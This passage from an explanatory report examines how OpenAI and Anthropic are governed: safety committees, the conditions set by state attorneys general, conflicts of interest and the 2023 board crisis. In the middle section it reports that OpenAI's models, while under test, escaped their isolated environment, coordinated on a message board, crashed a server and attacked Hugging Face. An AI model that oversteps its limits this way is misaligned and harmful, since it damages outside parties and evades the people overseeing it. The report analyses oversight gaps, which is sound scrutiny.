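In the power-grid example, Anthropic's directors could count the revenue in favour of release, but OpenAI's directors could not count it as a benefit to shareholders, even if a delay would halve the share price.

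The directors could still reach the same decision on other grounds. A director might argue that the model would speed up medical research, that its revenue would fund safety work, or that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Each is an argument about whether AGI will benefit humanity, so the rule seems to allow it. To prove a breach, someone would need evidence of the directors' actual reasons. Not For Private Gain has therefore asked the attorneys general to require that important safety decisions be recorded in writing when they are made.

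The rule's scope is also uncertain because, as Bracy observes, the charter does not define safety and security decisions. Halting a dangerous model must count as one and setting a subscription price almost certainly does not, but a contract with the Pentagon could be classified either way. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

### The Safety and Security Committee

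The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions on safety and security. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release or demand extra safeguards.

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, though the memorandum requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office the contract.

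When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has emerged since. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter also said the company had not pushed back.

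This shows that the committee uses its power, at least when the company cooperates. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so they cannot tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI. A three-month halt while a competitor launched would test the committee much more than a week's wait for a safety result.

A security failure in the summer of 2026 raised harder questions. During testing, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

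- **May 12:** AI agents begin to communicate on an internal message board.
- **June 27:** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **July 4:** agents crash an internal server.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumes the tests after patching the server.
- **July 21:** OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The power to halt a release could not prevent the damage, because the models did it before any release. The committee's oversight of development covered the tests, but it could step in only if someone told it about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. It later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

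Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the safety-only rule, partly because of this incident. The evidence for a breach is weak, because the rule binds directors and nothing public shows that the directors made these decisions or weighed profit in them. The incident is better evidence that the committee may lack the means to find problems early. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

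Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, adds to that doubt. When asked about safety research staff at the nonprofit, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer fairly describes who does the research but leaves out the Foundation's duty to check the company's work.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

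The non-objection conditions are in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. Most of the terms match, though only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. Besides the powers already described, the main conditions were:

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and follows the OpenAI Charter | No announced change; the Charter is still online |
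| Foundation-only directors | A second one within a year, besides Kolter | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Independent directors | A majority of the company's board, and all members of three key committees | Sam Altman is the only manager on the board; committee members are not public |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation staff, research and technology free of charge | The agreement is not public |
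| Public reporting | A report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | None by September; the first was due around late October |
| Meetings with California | Foundation directors available twice a year, senior company staff every quarter | No public record |
| Notice | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No known case by September |
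| Young users | Continued work to reduce risks to teenagers | New protections, but also lawsuits calling them inadequate |

The condition on resources favors the Foundation, because the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs if the company disagrees. The committee could therefore ask for full-time engineers to check the company's safety tests, and the company would have to provide them without charge.

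The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed commitment but noted that the promise would have to be in the legal charter to bind the company.

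Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, accepts that this met the requirement. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's published summary, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's memorandum says "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have taken an existing director off the company's board instead of adding a new one to the Foundation's.

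### What the attorneys general can do

If OpenAI broke a condition, Bonta could take the company to San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. The memorandum sets no fines, but a court could presumably order OpenAI to comply, for example by publishing a missing report. The agreement can end only with the written consent of both parties.

Both attorneys general can also act under their general powers over charities. If the Foundation's directors kept a reckless company board in place, or the committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, either could sue them for neglecting the mission. These powers cover more conduct than the conditions do, but neglect is harder to prove than a breach such as a missed deadline, because a bad safety decision may have been an honest mistake.

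The 21-day notice gives Bonta's office time to act on a proposed sale but no power to veto it. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the sale, but would have to go to court to stop it. For everyday oversight, the memorandum provides the office with meetings and information but no similar budget for experts.

Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. If OpenAI had hidden an important fact, the state could argue that the promise no longer held. Undoing the restructuring would still be very difficult after investors had relied on it to put in billions of dollars.

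### What might stop them acting

Information is probably the biggest obstacle for the attorneys general. Much of what they know about safety decisions comes from OpenAI, and the most important decisions may depend on technical evidence that few state lawyers can assess.

California also benefits from OpenAI's presence, which the memorandum credits with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic impact on the state. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's assurance that it would stay in California helped win approval for the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment among the state's gains. The commitment is subject to both boards' legal duties, so OpenAI could argue that harsh treatment had made leaving necessary. The attorneys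 general of both states are also elected, and a successor may care less about the agreement.

Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it had an investigation under way, and by September 2026 it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Neither investigation had publicly found that OpenAI broke a condition.

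OpenAI also faces pressure from outside charity law. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. Such investigations can change how OpenAI treats its users, but they do not determine whether the Foundation is doing its job.

### Musk's lawsuit

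Private citizens have little chance of enforcing the nonprofit's mission. Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's April 2025 court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision*.

Musk also sued OpenAI and Altman in his own name over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury in California rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

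The verdict removed a threat to the restructuring but did not decide whether OpenAI was meeting the states' conditions. Under the memorandum, its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, and the attorneys general were free to bring their own cases. The trial was useful to outsiders mainly for its testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

### A stock market listing

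OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In September, Altman said the company was delaying the listing amid concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Not For Private Gain wrote that month that OpenAI was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation could veto any new stock that weakened its Class N rights, and it would have to notify California before agreeing to such a change. As of September, OpenAI had not amended the company's charter since the restructuring, and no request to modify the conditions was public. New shares could still dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake, making its directors easier to remove.

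The committee's approval right is less certain because it depends on an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and this contract would remain in force after a listing. Bracy's coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose such governance risks to investors before it lists. Investors have good reason to want this disclosure, because they would be buying shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests whenever safety is at stake.

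### The Foundation and Anthropic's trust compared

The Foundation has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust, especially over model releases and a sale of the company, but the trust is more independent of the business it oversees. Some of the trust's terms described below come from documents that predate Anthropic's listing.

| Power or safeguard | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
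| Appointing directors | All of them | Four of seven; the nominating committee and employees can reject its choice for one seat |
| Removing directors | Any director, at any time | Its own four, with a check on removing one of them without cause |
| Changing the company's purpose | Veto | Probably no direct veto |
| Selling the company | Veto | Advance notice of certain major transactions |
| Halting a model release | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | No direct power; its directors can vote to stop a release |
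| Information and resources | Can require what it reasonably needs; its own board settles disputes | Can make reasonable requests; Anthropic can refuse on some grounds |
| Financial stake | 26% at the restructuring, plus a warrant | None |
| Who can end its powers | Its own board, by giving up the Class N stock | A large supermajority of shareholders, last reported as 85% |
| Who can take it to court | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic and certain long-standing shareholders |

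## How are conflicts of interest reviewed?

At both companies, directors with no personal interest in the decision do most of the review. Delaware law lets them approve a deal between the company and one of their colleagues, and courts rarely examine a deal approved this way. Outsiders usually find out afterwards, from a stock market filing or a journalist.

The rules differ according to what might sway a person's judgment:

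| Source of the conflict | Main rule | Who applies it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A financial stake in the company | Anthropic's trustees may not hold its stock, but directors may | The trust and the company; a court if someone sues | At a listed company, the holdings of directors and top executives |
| A role or stake in a firm that deals or competes with the company | Disinterested directors or shareholders can approve a deal; otherwise it must be fair | The board or one of its committees; a court if someone sues | At a listed company, most deals above $120,000 with insiders |
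| Loyalty to the people who chose you | An appointment does not by itself create a conflict | Usually nobody | Who elected each director |

### When a PBC director counts as disinterested

A PBC director with a conflict of interest can lose two protections described by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The safe harbour for balancing decisions covers only disinterested directors, and the rule that a failure to balance is not disloyal applies only if the director has no conflict.

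The PBC sections do not define "disinterested", and the MPower ruling did not clarify the term because the shareholders conceded the point. Delaware courts generally ask whether a director stands to gain or lose something important that other shareholders do not, or has a close tie to someone who does.

Ordinary shares usually pass that test, because all shareholders gain or lose together. Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code applies the same approach to PBCs. Dario Amodei owns about 240 million Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 price Krudy reported for the November offering. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, Amodei would lose about $2 billion, but he would still count as disinterested in a vote on the delay.

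Not counting stock ownership as a conflict of interest makes more sense at an ordinary company, where directors are supposed to pursue shareholders' gains. A PBC's directors also have to weigh the interests of people who own no shares, and a director with $20 billion in stock has a strong financial reason to favour shareholders. But companies often pay directors in stock, so if owning it counted as a conflict, few PBC boards could use the safe harbour.

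Owning shares can still create a conflict when a decision treats one class of stock differently from another. For example, a director whose preferred stock is repaid first in a sale might accept a low offer that leaves common shareholders with nothing. That would be a conflict at an ordinary company, so it is also one at a PBC.

### Deals with directors and controlling shareholders

Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law covers deals between a company and its insiders. Before 2025, it provided only that a deal was not invalid solely because an interested director took part in the board meeting, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025). It did not address whether the director had breached a duty. Courts often required defendants to prove that the price and the negotiations were fair, which is expensive even for defendants who win.

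The amended section, which Delaware's governor signed on March 25, 2025, gives companies ways to avoid that review. If they follow one, H2O explains, a court can neither award damages nor order another remedy for a breach of duty related to the conflict. A deal with a director qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The disinterested directors know the material facts, and a majority of them approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
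- A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favour it, in an informed vote free of coercion.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

A deal with a controlling shareholder needs approval either from a committee of disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and reject it or from disinterested shareholders in a vote, unless the deal is proven fair. A buyout that takes a company private needs both approvals, unless it is fair.

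Under the statute's definition, the trust and the Founder LLC both appear to be controlling shareholders of Anthropic, because the trust elects most of the board and the LLC holds most of the general vote. The trust is unlikely to sell anything to Anthropic, but a founder's other business might. If Anthropic put such a sale to a vote of disinterested shareholders, the founders' 50.1% would presumably not count, so ordinary investors could reject it.

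Under the amendment, courts also presume that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. A shareholder needs specific and substantial facts to show otherwise. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who runs one of the company's customers can usually count as independent if the customer's payments stay below 5% of the company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Rijo, and 5% of that is $815 million. So a customer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on Claude without automatically disqualifying its chief executive. Anthropic's board would still have to consider whether the relationship interfered with the director's judgment.

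The law does even less to address a director's loyalty to the people who chose them. Under section 144, a director's election by someone with an interest in a deal is not in itself evidence of a conflict. If the founders elected a director who then approved a contract with a founder's company, a shareholder challenging that director's independence would need other evidence, such as a job offer or a shared business.

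Courts have yet to settle many details of Delaware's new rules on conflicted transactions. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) predicted that the rules would be interpreted further as companies began to use them.

### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees have a stricter rule on money than the directors. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. It did not say how much. Because their pay does not depend on profits, trustees have no direct reason to favour a lucrative release. But a trustee who values the fee has a reason to stay on good terms with the other trustees, who decide on reappointments.

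Trustees can hold outside jobs, including some that connect them to Anthropic's customers. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences secure access to Claude and other AI models. He gave up his post as an AI adviser shortly before joining the trust but stayed on the faculty's committee on generative AI. The conflict looks minor, since a university contract is small for Anthropic and Stubbs is not known to profit from it.

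A trustee's close work with the company could matter more. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other work. Such work should help a trustee understand the business, but it could also make voting against the people who run it harder.

The clearest example of this risk is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. He joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who cannot own stock can still hope for a senior job at the company, and executives usually receive stock. Neither Kahn nor The Harvard Crimson mentions a waiting period between the two roles or says whether Cuéllar recused himself from any trust decisions while discussing the job.

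Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cuéllar did the company a favour as a trustee, and Anthropic may have gained an executive who takes the trust seriously. But a waiting period of a year or two would make future trustees less tempted to please a prospective employer.

The trustees must also consult Anthropic before appointing a new trustee. Anthropic described this consultation and the ban on financial stakes when it announced that the national security expert Richard Fontaine had joined. The ban removes one reason to favour the company, but a trustee might still feel some loyalty to the executives who supported the appointment.

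### Why trustees and directors have left

Two of the first five trustees resigned within eight months of the trust's announcement by Anthropic. An update to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the company's explanations. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

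Anthropic gave Christiano's new job as the reason he left and did not mention a conflict of interest. He would have had an obvious one if he had stayed, because he would have worked on AI safety for the government while helping to choose an AI company's directors. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, left the board without a published reason. loops presumes that he resigned in May 2026 over a conflict of interest but offers no evidence. Kreps was chief executive of the data company Confluent when he joined, and Anthropic praised his experience with data infrastructure in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. His work at Confluent was therefore part of why Anthropic wanted him, even if it later became a conflict.

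Resigning ends a conflict, but it can leave a seat empty for months, as Kreps's departure did. The trustees could avoid some of these vacancies by choosing people with fewer outside ties, but such people may know less about AI or have less experience running large organisations.

### Anthropic's directors and founders

Federal securities rules require a listed company to disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, one of their close relatives or anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock has a material interest. The company must also describe how it reviews these deals. Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review them, even at a controlled company.

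These rules may not cover Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic and own large stakes in it, because their Class N shares generally carry no vote. Anthropic still published financing agreements with both companies, but Rijo reports that it blacked out some terms, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Investors can therefore see that these shareholders are also suppliers, but can't tell whether Anthropic got a good price.

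A director's outside job can create a conflict of interest even if the two companies have no contract with each other. Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic has announced a life sciences research group and laboratory. If the board discussed which diseases that group should work on, Narasimhan might have to leave the discussion, because the plans could be useful to Novartis.

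At many listed companies, the committee that nominates directors also reviews their independence. Daniela Amodei, a founder and senior executive of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee, which KSL notes does not have to be independent. If that committee reviews conflicts, she could help judge whether a director was independent of management.

Some decisions benefit board members personally. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.75 million on security for Dario Amodei and $1.29 million on protection and transport for Daniela Amodei, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). The board relied on an outside firm's study of the risks to the siblings, and Anthropic disclosed the cost in its prospectus. That is a sensible way to handle a benefit of this size, especially as Anthropic's employees had faced threats.

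The arrangement over charities' shares is less usual. Dario Amodei votes stock owned by the two charities by proxy. Other people donated that stock, Dina reports, and they may assume that a charity decides how to vote its own shares.

Those votes would rarely decide a general vote unless the founders were split. They could also matter if Anthropic asked disinterested shareholders to approve a deal that benefited Amodei. Even if the charities had no interest in the deal, the person casting their votes would, so a court should probably exclude those shares.

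Anthropic has described the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity as voluntary and revocable. Anyone assessing the founders' financial interests should therefore count the pledged shares until the founders have given them away.

Rijo found that Anthropic employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E voting stock, so nobody has to judge whether the new job would affect how they vote.

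### Two boards at OpenAI

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the new company. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

The conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 rely more on requiring a majority of independent directors. But a director who does not work for OpenAI may still have investments or another business that depends on it.

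A director can be independent of management without being independent of the Foundation. When the restructuring closed, all of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

People who sit on both boards have divided loyalties when the Foundation and the company want different things. The Foundation might ask for 50 engineers to check the company's safety tests. As Foundation directors, they should want a thorough check, but as company directors they should also consider what else those engineers could build. Delaware courts do not excuse directors from their duties to one organisation just because they also serve another.

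The overlap would also complicate a sale of shares between the Foundation and the company. Because the Foundation is a controlling shareholder, the simplest way to protect the sale from legal challenge would be approval by a committee of disinterested company directors. If a court thought that a seat on the Foundation's board disqualified directors from that committee, a company with fully overlapping boards would have no one eligible to serve. It would then need a vote of the other shareholders or proof that the price was fair.

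The conditions partly address the problem for the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, so the chair can ask for a delay without also owing duties to the company's shareholders. Kolter meets this requirement. The rule does not apply to the other members, whom OpenAI named in 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three were on both boards after the restructuring.

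### Disputes over outside interests at OpenAI

Sam Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI when the restructuring closed, but he has invested in many other technology companies. This could give him a stronger financial interest in OpenAI's suppliers and partners than in OpenAI itself.

Wired reported in 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had invested. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that Altman then chaired, and that he had withdrawn from the talks.

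OpenAI disclosed more about its 2024 partnership with Reddit. It said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer had led the deal and that its independent directors had approved it. These were the right steps, but outsiders could not check whether the staff who negotiated the deal felt pressure to please their chief executive.

Until 2024, Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. But Helen Toner, a former director, said he had not told the board he owned it, and directors cannot review a conflict they do not know about.

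Other directors have had business interests close to OpenAI's. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. D'Angelo's company Quora runs Poe, an app that offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because his investment firm had backed AI companies.

OpenAI was still unlisted in autumn 2026, so it did not have to disclose its deals with insiders as a listed company must. Its draft prospectus was confidential. The public would therefore learn much more about these interests from a stock market listing than it does from the conditions set by the two states.

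### A compute contract, step by step

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic wants to pay a data centre company $10 billion over five years for computing power. A director elected by the trust owns 4% of the supplier and $15 million in Anthropic stock. If Anthropic overpaid by 5%, or $500 million, the director's share of the supplier's extra income would be $20 million before costs and taxes, while their share of Anthropic's loss would be about $5,000.

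The director has to tell the board about the stake and anything else that matters, such as a bonus the supplier would pay if the contract went through. Anthropic would later have to disclose the deal to investors, and it might also publish the contract, perhaps with the prices blacked out. The trustees might get no notice, because a purchase of computing power may not be among the transactions that require it.

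Under Section 144, only the disinterested directors' votes count, but the section does not require a director with a conflict to leave the meeting. A careful board would also keep that director out of the negotiations and discussion.

On a full board of seven, a director's absence can change which group has a majority:

| Who owns part of the supplier | Who should sit out | Trust's directors left | Other directors left |
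|---|---|---|---|
| A director elected by the trust | That director | 3 | 3 |
| Dario Amodei | Dario and Daniela Amodei | 4 | 1 |
| The director who is neither a founder nor elected by the trust | That director | 4 | 2 |

A conflict involving one of the trust's directors can remove the trust's majority on that decision, while a conflict involving Dario Amodei would enlarge it. If one trust director had a conflict and another of the trust's seats were vacant, two trust directors would remain against three others.

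The audit committee would normally review the contract. If the whole board decided instead, four of the six disinterested directors would have to approve it to satisfy section 144. The directors should ask for competing offers and check what similar computing power costs elsewhere. They could also hire an outside adviser, because Anthropic's own technical staff may have worked closely with the supplier.

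If the stake belonged to Dario Amodei, the board should assume that the stricter rules for controlling shareholders apply, since the founders vote the Class F share together. The board would need a committee of at least two disinterested directors with the power to turn down the contract. The trust's directors would be the obvious candidates.

**Court review.** A shareholder who thought Anthropic had overpaid could ask for its records. The 2025 amendments list directors' independence questionnaires among the documents shareholders can inspect if they have a proper reason. The $2 million minimum stake for suits over balancing would probably not apply, because the complaint would be about self-dealing. Before suing, the shareholder would have to ask the board to bring the suit, or show that too many directors had conflicts to consider the request fairly.

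The suit would almost certainly fail if the director had disclosed the stake and the other directors had properly approved the deal, even if the price later looked terrible. If the director had hidden the stake, the board's approval would not protect the director, who would have to prove that the deal was fair. The director could also have to pay damages, because a charter cannot exempt directors from damages for disloyalty.

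At OpenAI, the Foundation's board could also examine such a contract, but most of its members would already have considered it as directors of the company. Only those who serve solely on the Foundation's board would be reviewing it for the first time.

### Who checks from outside

No independent outsider has to approve a contract involving a conflict of interest before Anthropic signs it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish the company for hiding a deal but does not decide whether the price is fair. A court can decide that, but only after someone sues, and it has little to examine if the deal was properly approved.

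Trustees' conflicts of interest get even less outside attention. Bilanz calls the trust opaque. Anthropic is one of the few parties that can enforce the trust's terms in court, but it would be poorly suited to investigate a trustee it had just hired.

At OpenAI, the attorneys general can investigate the Foundation's directors, and California's attorney general can question them at their regular meetings. The attorneys general could require a list of each director's outside interests and of the votes from which directors recused themselves. If they have done so, they have not made it public.

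Government officials face much stricter rules. When Christiano moved from the trust to the AI Safety Institute, he became subject to a federal law that makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. No comparable criminal law covers decisions by the trustees or OpenAI's directors about a model's safety.

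## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days it agreed to take him back. The directors had legal authority over the company throughout, but they gave way because almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them.

### The board and its reasons

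Before the dismissal, the board had six members. Sam Altman and board chair Greg Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

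Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In his 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said this became feasible only after a series of departures left a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

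Investors could neither elect nor remove the directors. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that a nonprofit's board can properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

In public, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, which made its job harder. It gave no examples.

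### Five days in November

- **Friday, November 17:** The board dismisses Altman on a video call at noon and removes Brockman as chair. Microsoft gets a few minutes' notice. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman quits, and so do three others, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).
- **Saturday, November 18:** Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, press for Altman's return.
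- **Sunday, November 19:** The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and tells staff that it stands by its decision. Microsoft then announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI team there.
- **Monday, November 20:** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees sign a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signs too, and publicly regrets his part in the dismissal.
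- **Tuesday and Wednesday, November 21–22:** The board gives way, and OpenAI announces Altman's return.

The number of signatures kept rising on Monday, reaching 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of the day, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, that all existing directors then resign, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back.

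That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have given the board new managers but would not necessarily have kept OpenAI's staff.

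### Why the board gave way

OpenAI could have replaced a few researchers, but not 97% of its staff. The letter made the employees' threat to leave credible because each of them could see that nearly everyone else was prepared to go.

Microsoft made it much less risky for employees to leave OpenAI. The signatories wrote that it had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", in the text that MoneyCentral reproduces. Staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal came during a tender offer in which they could sell some of their shares. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes court evidence that includes a text message from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimating that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The message suggests that the parties considered compensating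 staff who moved, but not that Microsoft agreed to pay.

Investors had no vote on Altman's job, but OpenAI depended on their money. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and supplied much of the computing power. Fried and Reiter describe heavy lobbying by investors but do not report that any cut off funds. Investors may not have needed to, since a company about to lose its staff could hardly have raised more money. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis testified that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them".

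The board also lost the people it needed to run the company. Murati campaigned for Altman's return while serving as his replacement. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". The other three directors were still a majority of the four-member board, so they could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman.

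One argument for holding out was that the mission mattered more than the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that its collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these. A board might reasonably prefer to see its company close if it believed the company was about to cause a catastrophe.

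Microsoft's offer weakened that argument. If the directors had refused to yield, Altman could have led many of the same people at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above him. The directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of what they were supposed to oversee.

### The settlement and the outside review

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, though Altman regained his in March 2024. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. The staff had won most of what they wanted without carrying out their threat, and OpenAI announced that it had lost no employees.

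The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Stokel-Walker reports that the review found a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and that she believed Taylor himself had raised his many connections to Altman as a possible conflict. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

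### What the former directors said later

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves, and cited the departure of "senior safety-focused talent" after Altman's return. Toner also gave some of the reasons for the dismissal on a podcast that year.

The fullest account came from the Musk lawsuit. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six complaints about Altman had contributed:

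- He was slow to add an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which the directors came to doubt.
- He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a joint safety board review.
- He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should leave the board.
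- He misrepresented the legal department as having said that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety board review.

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors handled his removal.

### Did the board lack power?

OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of the chief executive within a week, although no court or regulator intervened and no investor had the votes to overrule the directors. The speed of the reversal is the best evidence that the board's legal control wasn't enough to make the dismissal last. The nonprofit controlled the company, but employees could leave, and Microsoft, the company's main partner, was ready to hire them.

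Still, the board had some power. It removed Altman, and when he returned, he had lost his board seat and faced an investigation. Different choices by the directors could also have changed the outcome. They could dismiss a chief executive, but for the dismissal to last, enough staff had to accept it.

### Did it use its power badly?

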